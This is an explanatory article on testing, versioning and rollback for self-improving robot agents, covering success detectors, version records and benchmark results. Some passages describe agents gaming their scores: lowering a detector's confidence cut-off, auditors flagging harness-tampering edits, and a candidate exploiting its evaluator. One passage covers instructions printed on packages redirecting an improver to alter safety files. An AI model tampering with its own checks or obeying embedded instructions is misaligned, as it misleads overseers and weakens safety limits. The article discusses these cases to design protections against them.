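# Testing and rollback for self-improving AI agents in noisy, real-time physical environments

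## How agents improve themselves in the physical world, and where testing gets hard

A self-improving agent is an AI system that uses its own experience to change itself in ways that it keeps for later tasks. In robotics, the experience is attempts at physical work such as grasping, folding, packing or restocking shelves, and the change is usually a new version of the software that controls the machine. Robots have learned by trial and error for decades. A newer approach is to do this after deployment with vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that real robots' success rates rose over a few hours or a few rounds of such practice.

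Operators of a self-improving agent need to know whether each new version is better than the old one, and how to restore the old one if it is not. Operators of ordinary web services face the same two problems and have good routines for them. They run automated tests, release the new version to a few users first, and restore the previous version within minutes if something breaks. Robot operators can use these routines only in part because of how robots improve themselves.

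### One machine and its loop

A hypothetical packing arm picks items out of a bin and places them in cartons. Its improvement loop is a repeated cycle of acting, scoring the outcome, proposing a change, and accepting or rejecting it. During the day, the arm's policy, the learned part that turns sensor readings into actions, carries out trials. Each trial is one attempt at a task from a defined starting condition. A success detector, a sensor-based program or model, labels each trial a success or a failure. At night, a training program uses the labelled trials to produce a candidate, a proposed new version that has not yet replaced the incumbent, the version now in service. A rule called a gate decides whether the candidate may move to the next stage. If the candidate goes into service in the morning, its trials become the next night's training data, so a bad version both packs cartons poorly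 and harms the data used to train its successor.

Suppose a warehouse runs 16 of these arms, each making 100 picks an hour, and tests a new candidate every night. If the incumbent succeeds on 90% of picks, 160 of the fleet's 1,600 picks an hour fail. A candidate that succeeds on 85% would add 80 failures an hour if it took over every arm, while one that succeeds on 92% would remove 32.

Suppose the fleet's success rate drops to 86%. The drop may be a regression, which is a loss of performance or safety caused by a new version. Or it may be due to drift, a change in the environment, sensors or hardware that alters performance without any software change, such as a supplier switching to glossier bags or a camera moving on its mount. Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the agent's software and stored state, can fix a regression, but it doesn't change the bags or pick up what the arm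 has dropped. Dropped objects require a reset, in which a person or machine moves objects to return the physical scene to a usable starting condition.

### What the agent can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into updates to a model's weights and updates to the software around it. It describes weight updates as slower but more stable, and software updates as typically faster and easier to reverse. A more detailed list is useful for machines with bodies.

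Policy weights are the numbers inside the neural network. Training changes many of them at once, and nobody can read the difference between two versions the way a programmer reads an edited file. Memory holds notes that the agent can retrieve later, such as a note that blue pouches slip unless the fingers close low. Skills are reusable routines, such as a program for separating two boxes that have stuck together. Both are usually part of the harness, the software around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and control code. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) define the harness as all software outside the main decision-making model, including the rules for when to call that model, how to verify a result and when to stop. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions.

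Changes of this kind can make a large difference even when the model's weights stay the same. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports two controlled comparisons. In RPG, a system that repairs its own skill library, success on four simulated tasks rose from 65.0% to 92.5% over 40 episodes, with the model, prompt, perception and test budget held fixed. In SHAPER, a revised harness running the same skills raised accuracy from 41.1% to 49.8% on 231 held-out questions about embodied reasoning, though this result does not measure success in physical trials.

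The remaining items on the list affect the arm indirectly. Reward code converts a recorded trial into the score that training tries to raise. Eureka, for example, writes and revises such code using training feedback. Adding a term to the code changes which motions training favours. If a revision merely relabels failures as successes, the score rises but the arm packs no better. Training code selects the trials, sets the learning algorithm and produces the candidate. ENPIRE lets an agent edit the training code.

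### Learner and improver

Editing a grasp and editing the procedure that trains grasps are different acts, and Han and colleagues put the difference into two equations. They write $x$ for the learner: the policy, predictive models and skills with which the robot does its work. They write $\varphi$ for the improver, the procedure that gathers experience, builds feedback, and proposes and accepts changes. With $D_t$ for the experience available in round $t$, the first equation updates the learner:

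$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t)$$

In words: the current improver takes the current learner and the latest experience and, through an update operation $U$, produces the next learner. The second equation updates the improver:

$$\varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The revision operation $R$ takes the current improver, the learner and the same experience, and produces the next improver. On the packing arm, $x_t$ is Monday's policy, $D_t$ is Monday's labelled picks, and $U$ is the overnight training run. If the training procedure doesn't change, then $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$ and only the learner changes, through the first equation. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the system revises $\varphi$, keeps the revision, and uses it to produce later learners.

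Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on how it is used. A predictive model is part of the learner when it plans the arm's next motion, and part of the improver when it generates practice data overnight. One stored file can have both roles, and restoring an old version of it then changes both how the machine acts and how it will learn.

Han and colleagues also sort the evidence for any claim of improvement into four levels. The last column applies these levels to the packing arm.

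| Level | Claim | Evidence required | Packing-arm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation within one task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and a reset discards the change | After a slip the arm grips lower, then starts the next item as before |
| L1 | Lasting gain in capability | Something retained from experience benefits later, independent attempts | A policy trained on Monday's picks packs more items on Tuesday |
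| L2 | Inherited change of process | The system revises part of its improver, and the revision governs later updates | The system rewrites the rule that selects picks for training and goes on using it |
| L3 | Verified gain in the improver | From the same starting learner, with matched resources and independent tests, the revised improver produces larger gains | Starting from one policy, the new rule yields better successors than the old rule |

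L2 does not imply that the revision helped. To measure that, Han and colleagues define an improver's gain as $G(\varphi) = J(U_{\varphi}^{B}(x_0)) - J(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the shared starting learner, $B$ the resource budget and $J$ the score on held-out tasks. They then take the expected difference between the revised improver's gain and the original's. If the old procedure takes a 90% policy to 92% and the new one takes it to 95%, the difference is three points in favour of the new procedure. But the difference is also three points if the old procedure lowers the policy to 85% and the new one lowers it to 88%, so Han and colleagues also ask for a positive absolute gain.

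The levels rank evidence, not a robot's autonomy. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) grades autonomy on a separate scale from L0 to L5, starting with direct remote control. Most published systems belong low on the evidence scale. Dong and colleagues find that much of the work they survey reaches self-improvement, but few systems make a recursive update.

### What real robots have gained, and what people supplied

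Two systems show the loop running on hardware. Both keep their learning procedure fixed, so what they offer is evidence at L1.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks. Four were grocery jobs, such as opening and restocking a freezer, and four were long jobs of three to five minutes, such as brewing tea or packing shoes. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how likely a motion in a given situation is to lead to success, and training shifts the policy towards motions with high estimates. The first training stage used only stored data. The second ran on the live fleet for four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of new experience. Freezer restocking succeeded 83% of the time for a policy trained on demonstrations alone, 92% after the stored-data stage, and 97% after the live stage.

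A five-point gain on one task is weak evidence by itself. A variant of the method that differed only in how it estimated value fell from 100% to 92% on the freezer task after live practice. The average across all eight tasks, which rose from 0.88 to 0.95 in the live stage, is stronger evidence, although the long tasks are scored on graded steps rather than plain success.

People had put in far more time than the robots' 60 hours. The stored data included 336.6 hours of expert demonstrations and 187.9 hours of "play", in which an operator deliberately explored ways the task could fail. During the live stage, operators took over when they judged a trial needed correcting, and trained evaluators scored the long jobs. Every 50 training steps, the system sent a new policy to the whole fleet, and each robot loaded it between trials. The published algorithm has no check at that point that could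 block a policy, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of an explicit model of execution safety among the method's limitations.

_π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method developed at the company Physical Intelligence that trains robots in rounds instead of continuously. The robots attempt a task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A value network learns from those labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The training program then marks each recorded action as positive if it improved that prediction by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. It trains the policy on all of the data, with the mark as an extra input. When deployed, the policy runs with that input set to positive. On real robots, adding these attempts to the training more than doubled successful completions per hour for folding varied laundry and for making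 espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate.

People again contributed heavily, providing demonstrations, success labels, resets and, for most tasks, corrections by remote control. T-shirt folding used no corrections in its two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round.

In each round of RECAP, Amin and colleagues start again from the original pretrained network and train it on all the data collected so far, because they found that this kept the policy from drifting over successive rounds. Each version therefore passes on mostly data to the next. If an engineer rolled back to last week's weights but left this week's trials in the dataset, those trials would influence the policy again after the next training run.

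A larger fleet has since improved without new human demonstrations or corrections after its initial training, though operators still labelled every outcome and reset every scene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a method that searches successful trials from any robot for moments similar to the last few seconds before a failure, then trains more heavily on what those robots did. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 95 to 118 successes in 120 test trials. The test robots had contributed no training data.

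*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that current demonstrations generally involve bounded sets of tasks, short deployments or controlled environments, and that nothing in the literature it surveys establishes that agents can operate unattended for long periods across a broad domain.

### Where the routines of software release break down

**Noisy data.** Ordinary release testing relies on two assumptions that may not hold in a physical trial: that a failed test points to a fault, and that the same code gives the same answer when retested on the same input. Han and colleagues describe a camera image that shows a well-placed grasp while the object is slipping, and a part that looks aligned in its socket but has not gone in far enough. A packing arm whose detector relies on one overhead camera will record some slipping grasps as successes. Outcomes also vary, since the same policy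 can lift one pouch and drop an identical one a minute later because the contents have settled differently. The labels are also used in training, so a scoring mistake distorts the next candidate as well as the comparison. A second model that depends on the same camera offers little protection, because both can accept the same error.

**Real-time interaction.** A web service can queue a request while engineers switch versions, and a slow answer is usually still right. Release practice assumes both conditions. The robots used by Wang and colleagues receive 30 commands a second, and their policy issues commands in blocks of 30, so the robot commits to about a second of motion before it plans again. Delay is therefore part of the behaviour under test. Suppose the packing arm picks items from a belt moving at half a metre per second, and a candidate policy recognises them more accurately than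 the incumbent but takes 100 milliseconds longer. The target will be five centimetres further along the belt by the time the arm moves. A test on recorded images would favour the candidate because a late response doesn't change an item's position in the recording. Switching versions also needs care because the arm may be holding an item mid-lift.

**Physical limits.** Robots run tests slowly, break down, and are hard to reset exactly, so software teams can't rely on their usual assumption that they can run thousands of inexpensive tests from identical starting states. In one eight-hour run, the 16 robots of Wang and colleagues completed 1,604 episodes, or about one per robot every five minutes. In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, and the resulting downtime stayed at 1.3% of robot time only because a control system restarted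 failed workers in place. Dong and colleagues point out that a program can set the state of a simulated environment, but restoring a real scene takes physical action. Han and colleagues note that even returning a robot to the same pose may not restore the condition of the object or the temperature of the motors.

**Unpredictable consequences.** Software teams expect their tests to cover what matters about a release, and expect the old version, once restored, to behave as it did before. RECAP's box-assembly results cast doubt on the first expectation. After one round of practice, the success rate rose but throughput fell; after the second, throughput was double its starting level. Testing only the success rate would have let a slower machine into service, but testing throughput would have rejected a version that was a step toward a much better one.

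The packing arm shows how the second expectation can fail. A candidate might learn to grip harder, so that it drops fewer items and its measured success rate reaches 93%. But it also crushes the contents of some cartons, which nobody discovers until customers open them, and wears down the rubber pads on the fingers. Restoring the incumbent repairs neither the goods nor the pads, and with worn pads the incumbent succeeds on 87% of picks, down from 90%. An engineer who saw only the software record, which shows the old version restored unchanged, would attribute the three-point drop to drift.

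## Deciding what the agent may change and recording each version

Before the improvement loop starts, people need to decide which files make up a version, which of them the agent may rewrite, and which it must be unable to change. Rollback and testing both depend on these decisions, because operators can't restore an earlier version unless they saved all of it and can't trust a test that the agent could have altered.

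### What a restorable version contains

Suppose the packing arm's new policy performs badly and an engineer restores last week's weights. The arm now misses most flat pouches, although it picked them reliably last week, because the engineer did not restore the small file that records the range of motion in the training data. Like many robot policies, this one outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and the control code uses that range to convert them to distances. Last week the range was 0 to 40 cm above the bin floor, so an output of −0.9, one twentieth of the way up the scale, sent the fingers to 2 cm. This week's data included taller bins, and the training program changed the range in the file to 0 to 60 cm. The restored weights still output −0.9, but the fingers now stop at 3 cm and close above the pouch.

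Engineers call these conversion ranges normalization statistics. Han and colleagues list them with the policy and the memory as things that must be identical when two improvers start from the same learner, and a rollback must restore all of them.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) reports another mismatch between parts, measured in simulation. Instructions that a robot agent had learned while running on one language model were given to a different model. That model passed 21 of 99 test episodes with the starting instructions and 13 with the learned ones. It followed the learned advice to descend to an object in a single move, but it miscalculated the height. The arm's tools rejected 108 of its moves with the learned instructions, compared with 14 with the starting ones.

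Safety equipment can also become mismatched with the agent after an update. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should assess the policy, image processing, action interface, monitor and backup controller together. Some monitors predict failures from signals inside the policy network. Retraining the network changes those signals, so a monitor whose alarm level was set for one version may miss failures in another.

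The table applies this to the packing arm.

| Part of the version | Packing-arm example | Possible result if a rollback leaves it behind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | The network that turns images into motions | The arm keeps the newer motions |
| Conversion ranges | Heights from 0 to 40 cm | Movements come out at the wrong scale |
| Memory and instructions | A note to close the fingers low on blue pouches | Advice written for the newer policy misdirects the older one |
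| Skills and tools | A program for separating stuck boxes | The program calls a function that the older controller lacks |
| Controller and camera software | Command rate, image cropping | The policy receives images or timing unlike its training data |
| Calibration | The camera's measured position relative to the arm | The arm reaches beside the item |
| Thresholds | Detector cut-off, grip-force limit, alarm level | Alarms tuned to the newer policy miss the older one's failures |
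| Training-data record | The list of picks used for training | The next training run brings back the rejected version's influence |
| Improver | Training code and the rule for selecting picks | The same procedure produces the same bad candidate again |

A saved calibration file can be out of date by the time operators restore the version it belongs to. If someone knocked the camera on Wednesday, Monday's file describes a position the camera is no longer in. Operators should keep the old file because they need it to explain the old results, but they should measure the camera's position again before running the restored version.

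### What stays out of the agent's reach

Zhou and colleagues put a verification stage inside the improver, where it decides which changes to keep. They put an independent evaluator outside the improver, with test tasks and a scoring criterion that the improver cannot read, train on or modify. They separate the two because a verification stage that judged changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without improving the robot. They also keep the safety rules outside the improver, since a revised verification stage might relax them.

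On the packing arm, four things need this protection: the test items and bins, the definition of a successful pick, the limits on speed and force, and the rule for accepting a candidate. The nightly training program may read the day's labelled picks, but it should not have permission to write to any of the four, or to read the test items or the results on them.

Suppose that barrier is missing, and the agent may edit the confidence cut-off its success detector uses to count a pick as successful. At a cut-off of 0.8, the detector correctly labels all of 1,000 picks, of which 900 succeed and 100 fail. The agent lowers the cut-off to 0.5, and the detector now labels 40 of the failures as successes. The recorded success rate rises from 90% to 94%, although the arm packs exactly as before. The next training run also uses those 40 failed picks as good examples. This can happen without any intention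 to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores higher will keep this edit.

Agents made only of software often make edits that distort their scores or are otherwise improper. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit the published runs of five systems. The model flagged such edits in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system.

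Blocking write access is not enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) points out that a program that proposes changes can exploit its evaluator as a predictable part of the environment. The paper also proves that if a candidate's behaviour can depend on the gate's decision, any gate that always returns a verdict will sometimes accept a change that is not an improvement or reject one that is. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, which is a reason to restrict what a candidate may contain.

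Repeated testing also leaks information. If the packing arm's operators try 100 candidates on the same 50 items and keep the highest scorers, some of the winners will be candidates that happen to suit those items. Han and colleagues recommend a concealed audit, a test on separate outcomes that sends no feedback to the updates it assesses. The arm's operators could use one set of items for nightly decisions and another for occasional checks, replacing the second set once its results have influenced a design choice.

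Text that the agent reads could also lead it to change the protected files. Zhou and colleagues warn that instructions embedded in outside content can redirect an agent, so nothing in a log may give the improver permission to change a safety requirement or disable a stop. An improver that reads the text printed on packages faces this risk.

### An arm that may rewrite only its instructions

Yang and Xu built an agent whose changes are short enough for a person to check line by line. A language model controls a simulated six-axis arm with a two-finger gripper, using nine basic tools for actions such as measuring the scene, moving the gripper tip and closing the fingers. The model's weights never change. The agent may rewrite only two lists in the text the model reads, one of rules about how to act and one of facts about the arm and its tools. The tasks are tabletop rearrangements, such as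 sorting cubes or building a tower. The model may take at most 14 turns per task, and each turn can include several tool calls.

One round of improvement goes as follows.

1. **Practice.** The agent attempts 24 training tasks with its current instructions, and the system stores every tool call and result.
2. **Proposal.** A proposer, also a language model, reads the failures, the three successes that used the fewest requests, and the results of the last two candidates. It then writes a full new set of rules and facts.
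3. **Static gate.** A program checks the text before the arm tries it. The rules may take up at most 12 bullet points and 2,400 characters. They may not contain numbers, colours, object names or task names, or tell the agent to skip a check. Facts may contain numbers, but each number must appear in a tool result that the fact cites. One accepted fact gives the arm's reach as 0.12 to 0.46 metres and cites call 5 of a failed episode. The program drops any fact that fails, and the proposer gets three tries to produce acceptable text.
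4. **Paired validation.** The agent attempts 24 other tasks three times with the current instructions and three times with the candidate's, and the system compares the results task by task.
5. **Decision.** The candidate replaces the incumbent if it passes at least three more of the 72 episodes and has no more unsafe ones. Any contact between the robot and the table makes an episode unsafe.

The ban on numbers discourages rules that fit only one scene, such as a fixed height for one stack of cubes. The citation requirement keeps guessed measurements out. The acceptance margin is lenient. A candidate with no real effect would clear it about 28% of the time, so Yang and Xu base their claims on separate tests.

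Those tests used 33 tasks, each attempted three times, with sequences of moves that differed from those in the practice tasks. With the starting instructions, 42 of the 99 episodes passed. With the instructions that the agent kept in each of five runs, between 60 and 84 passed, a gain of 18 to 42. The instructions from three of those runs were also tested on a second held-out set, where the gain was 38 to 40.

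Yang and Xu revised the procedure between runs, sometimes after seeing held-out results, so the held-out tasks could have influenced the design even though the agent never saw them. Their cleanest evidence comes from six later runs in which the procedure stayed fixed. Four of those runs produced instructions that gained 24 to 42 episodes on the first held-out set, and the other two kept the starting instructions.

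The restrictions on the text make it easier to audit, but Yang and Xu's experiment provides no evidence that they raise success. When Yang and Xu removed only the number ban and the citation requirement from the full procedure, the single run they tried scored 76, close to the complete version's 77 and 79. A stripped-down variant that kept every new set of lessons, with no gate and no validation, did fall from 42 passes to 24 after four rounds, and its lessons had begun to name practice tasks and specify heights from particular scenes. But that variant also lacked several other components, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing restrictions alone.

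The gain is narrow because every failure of the starting instructions on the first held-out set came from running out of requests, and the learned rules mostly led the model to put a whole pick-and-place into one request. Four of the five kept sets of instructions used 9.5 to 10.9 requests per episode, against 12.7 at the start, while the number of tool calls did not fall. With a limit of 20 requests, the starting instructions passed 68 episodes and three learned sets passed 83 to 89. The learned rules also drop some checks between moves. That does little harm in a simulator whose arm moves exactly as commanded, but a real arm slips and misses, and the dropped checks might have caught those errors.

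#### Changing the improver

Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the proposer's method, the text that guides it in analysing failures and writing rules. In the first attempt, the system produced three new methods and kept none. Each was full of operating tips for this particular arm, such as how high to hover, instead of advice on how to learn. For the second attempt, Yang and Xu added a gate that rejects any method naming the robot's tools, parts, objects or motions. The system accepted one of the next three rewrites. Using its instructions, the arm passed 112 of 144 episodes, compared with 83 for the original method. But the original had scored 117 in the first attempt, so bad luck may explain some of the difference.

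In a fresh comparison, each method was run three times from the same starting instructions. The original method's runs scored 42, 82 and 42 of 99 on the first held-out set, and the new method's scored 79, 84 and 66. The new method looks more reliable, but three runs of each are too few to be sure. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a difference in the new method's favour at least as large as the one observed would be 15% on the first set and 10% on the second held-out set, under a test that treats each run as one observation. On Han and colleagues' scale, the accepted rewrite is evidence of an inherited change of process (L2), but a verified gain in the improver (L3) remains unproven.

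Similar comparisons in software have been no more decisive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that *STOP*, a program that improves programs, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

#### Seven contacts with the table

Across all the held-out tests, the gripper touched the table in seven episodes, all from improved instructions. Yang and Xu replayed them and found that the rear of the right finger always touched first. This part sits 12 mm below the tip when the gripper points straight down, but the tools report only the tip's position. Six of the contacts followed a command that put the tip 12 mm above the table. That left the finger only a fraction of a millimetre of clearance, which the closing movement used up. In the seventh, the gripper tilted by 8.5 degrees and the finger touched the table while the tip was still 20 mm above it.

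The comparison with the starting instructions is not quite fair, because that version ran out of requests more often and so made fewer grasps in which contact could happen. The cause is still clear: the agent could not record the hazard, because no tool reports where the finger is and the gate admits only facts that cite a tool result. This rule keeps out invented measurements, but also true ones that the sensors miss. The proposer's information showed that an episode was unsafe, but not how much clearance would have made it safe.

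Yang and Xu conclude that the limit belongs in the motion software, which the agent could not change and which would refuse commands that bring any part of the gripper too close to the table. They did not test this fix. For the packing arm, this means engineers should set the protected limits from measurements of the complete machine, including hoses, brackets and the backs of the fingers, before the agent starts looking for faster ways to work.

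### Readable edits and weight updates

A reviewer of Yang and Xu's agent can read each new rule, trace a fact to the measurement behind it, and delete one line while keeping the rest. When an agent learns through weight updates instead, the reviewer can check only which trials went into training, which code ran, and how the new policy behaves in tests. To undo part of the change, the team has to train again.

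Readable changes can still produce large gains. In *Zetta ζ*, Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026) froze a robot policy's weights and let agents write two kinds of code around it. Critics are short programs that monitor the robot during a task for problems such as a collision or stalled progress. Recovery skills are routines that take over when a critic flags a problem and a supervising model approves. In simulation, success rose from 34.5% to 90.8% on the LIBERO-Pro manipulation tasks and from 73.6% to 93.6% on the RoboCasa household tasks. Skills learned while placing objects on a stove also raised success at a sink from 58% to 82% without further tuning.

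Ding and colleagues also restrict changes to low-level control parameters. Their diagnosis program looks for a fault in the high-level logic first and changes these parameters only if no higher-level repair resolves the failure. They chose this order because tuning a parameter until one failed episode succeeds often makes the robot perform worse from other starting positions. A validation step tests each repair on separate starting conditions, and the system stores accepted repairs as a versioned package.

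Readable edits work best when the robot already has the necessary movements but uses them badly, for example by looking too often, retrying in the wrong way, or failing to notice a slip. They can add a recovery routine, but they don't change the frozen policy's own motions. Training can change those motions, including details that are hard to put into words, such as how cloth moves during a fold. Weight updates produced the gains that Amin and colleagues measured on real robots folding laundry and making espresso. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same robot from the same start, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

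A readable edit can still be harmful. A reviewer who approved the text in Yang and Xu's experiment would have had little chance of spotting the finger hazard, because the text did not mention the missing 12 mm. A small edit can also affect later training. Zhou and colleagues point out that new skills and recovery routines change which trials the robot collects, and those trials may train the next policy. Suppose the packing arm gains a recovery routine on Tuesday and trains on the resulting picks that night. Deleting the routine on Wednesday does not remove its influence from the new weights, so the version record has to link the routine to those weights.

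### Version records and release tickets

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps such links for teams that repeatedly retrain robot policies. Language-model agents review the trials and draft the records, while fixed rules check the format. The system relies on hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, so a changed file no longer matches the fingerprint on record. Three records matter most for rollback.

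The **dataset lock** freezes the training set before training begins. It lists the selected trials, the hashes of their reviews, the robot and task settings, and the version of the software that converted the data. If the packing arm starts crushing cartons, an engineer can use the lock to find which picks its policy learned from.

The **policy record** identifies the trained weights by their hash and lists the parent policy, dataset lock, code revision and training results. It also lists the other components the policy is compatible with and the version to return to if the policy fails. The record cannot be changed once written. The minimal record has no entry for an agent's notes or skill library, so a team whose agent keeps these would have to add entries for them.

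The **deployment ticket** recommends one of four actions: deploy, hold, roll back, or collect more data. It lists the evidence, the risks that block release, the approvals required and the rollback target. Readers can then tell whether a candidate was held because its tests covered too few situations or because it fails at something its parent could do. The ticket is only advice, and laboratory staff approve the action and switch the policy with their own tools.

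The system saves each correction as a new record and keeps the original. If an operator overrules a review, the new record includes a reference to the old one and the reason for the change. A team may later need this history to find out why a bad trial entered the training set.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting a candidate from releasing it, and a ticket should record the two separately. Acceptance makes the candidate the starting point for later versions, while release authorises it to operate a machine under stated conditions. The packing arm's operators might accept a candidate as the basis for further training but release it only for light items. Zhou and colleagues also recommend that each version's record include the physical conditions and any human interventions, because a policy can otherwise appear to have succeeded alone when people had to intervene 20 times.

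Test results need version labels too. Yang and Xu stored every episode with a label covering the instructions, the model, its settings and the simulator, so that results from different versions could never mix. They also learned to record why an episode ended. In their first run, the system counted 30 episodes as task failures when they had ended because the connection to the language model dropped.

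Keeping records of this kind takes little storage and can save staff time. *RoboLineage* reports tests on three types of real robot, in which the structured records took 68 kibibytes per trial, about 0.09% of the space used by the raw data. Staff time before training fell from 130 minutes to 54 per session of 30 trials, mostly because people no longer watched every video in full. Policies trained on the resulting data succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 93.1% when experts managed the data by hand. The automatic review accepted 4 of 194 trials that experts had rejected into the training set.

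These experiments measured review quality, policy performance and staff time, but not the separate effect of the locks and tickets, or whether a team could rebuild an old policy from its record. The packing arm's operators could check the rebuilding themselves by saving, with each release, a few hundred camera images and the movements, in centimetres, that the arm's software computes from them. After a rollback, the same images should produce the same movements. In the flat-pouch example, this check would have shown a height of 3 cm instead of the recorded 2 cm before the arm reached into a bin.

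## Scoring physical outcomes with imperfect sensors

People labelled the trials in RECAP and in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. A loop that runs all night without staff needs a success detector instead. Some detectors are hand-written rules, such as counting an item as held if the fingers stop more than 4 mm apart. Others are small image classifiers trained for one task. A growing number are vision-language models, which take the instruction and a video of the trial and output whether the robot followed the instruction. All of them infer a physical fact from partial readings, so some of their labels are wrong.

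### How a failure passes for a success

The table gives five causes of wrong labels, with examples from the packing arm.

| Cause | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The arm blocks the camera's view of a pouch that missed the carton | A second camera, or moving the arm aside before the final image |
| Hidden slip | The image shows a pouch between the fingers while it is sliding out | Finger torque, touch sensing, or the weight after lifting |
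| Insufficient depth | A box rests on the carton's rim and looks packed from above | The height of the fingers at release, or a side camera |
| Delayed outcome | The grip crushes the contents, and a customer finds out days later | Opening some cartons, and tracing returns to the version that packed them |
| Miscalibration | A finger sensor reads 5 mm too wide, so an empty grip passes the 4 mm rule | Closing the fingers on a block of known width |

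*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real-robot collections, and found several of these errors. One detector reported that a gripper was holding some grapes because they lined up with the jaws in one camera view, although two other views showed them on the table. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In the written reasoning that the researchers inspected, this detector often mentioned the doubtful point but still answered "success". They reviewed these cases without a fixed protocol, so the examples show how errors arise but not how common each kind is.

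### Correcting the success rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no detector. The true-positive rate, $s$, is the share of real successes that it labels successes. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of real failures that it labels successes. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the observed rate $o$ is

$$o = \theta s + (1-\theta) f$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

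$$\theta = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

True success equals $(\text{observed success} - f) / (s - f)$. The formula comes from disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose the packing arm's detector has $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, and the incumbent truly succeeds on 90% of picks. In 1,000 picks, the detector passes 855 of the 900 successes and 20 of the 100 failures, so the observed success rate is 87.5%. The formula gives the true rate, $(0.875 - 0.20)/0.75 = 0.90$.

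Suppose a candidate actually succeeds on only 85% of picks, but tends to leave missed items balanced on the carton's rim, where they look packed in the overhead camera's images. The detector counts 60% of the candidate's failures as successes.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 90% | 85% |
| $s$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $f$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Observed success | 87.5% | 89.75% |
| Corrected with the incumbent's $s$ and $f$ | 90% | 93% |
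| Corrected with each version's own $s$ and $f$ | 90% | 85% |

The candidate is worse than the incumbent, but its raw score is 2.25 points higher. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on the incumbent widens this false lead to three points. A gate based on either comparison would accept the candidate. One in ten of the successes recorded for the next training run would then actually be a failure, compared with one in 44 with the incumbent.

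Operators therefore have to remeasure $s$ and $f$ for each candidate, because both rates depend on how that policy fails as well as on the detector. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same reversal in real data from language models. On a set of biology questions, one model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than another's. When both models' scores were corrected with a single set of error rates, the better model appeared 33.0 points worse under one judge and 21.8 points worse under a second.

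### Measured error rates

Accuracy is a poor way to choose a detector. If the incumbent succeeds on 90% of picks, a detector that labels every pick a success is 90% accurate but catches no failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found the opposite bias in a published detector, RoboFAC-7B. Its reported accuracy of 80.6% came from a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, and on a balanced set it labeled 58 of 60 attempts as failures.

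They therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of $s$ and $1-f$. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best of their 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on contact, such as seating a part fully. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Detectors also lose accuracy on data other than their developers' own. *Guardian* (2025) reports a detector that recognises 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones on its developers' tests, which gives $s = 0.91$ and $f = 0.24$. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.84 on those tests but averaged 0.63 in *FailBench*. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports a balanced accuracy of 0.952 on 268 new episodes from the robot model used in training. Chen also measures the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, which fell from 0.993 to 0.890 on 459 episodes from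 unfamiliar laboratories and robots. Without Chen's robot training, the same network scored 0.900 on those 459 episodes.

The next table converts balanced accuracy into $s - f$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The correction divides by $s - f$, and the last column shows how far a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected estimate.

| Detector and test | Balanced accuracy | $s - f$ | Effect of a one-point error |
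|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev, familiar robot model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 points |
| Guardian, developers' tests | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *FailBench* average | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.9 points |
| Guardian, *FailBench* average | 0.63 | 0.26 | 3.8 points |
| Best detector on contact-rich assembly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5 points |

A detector built for one scene can do much better. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to score real robot arms on five tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer and moving a toy eggplant to a sink. Each classifier needed about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes to collect. Across six policies, the automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run evaluations. In 50 eggplant trials that were checked closely, the system wrongly scored three as successes, each after a failed reset. An eggplant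 left in the sink by the previous trial looks like a success before the arm has moved, so a detector should also check the scene before each trial.

### When training exploits the detector

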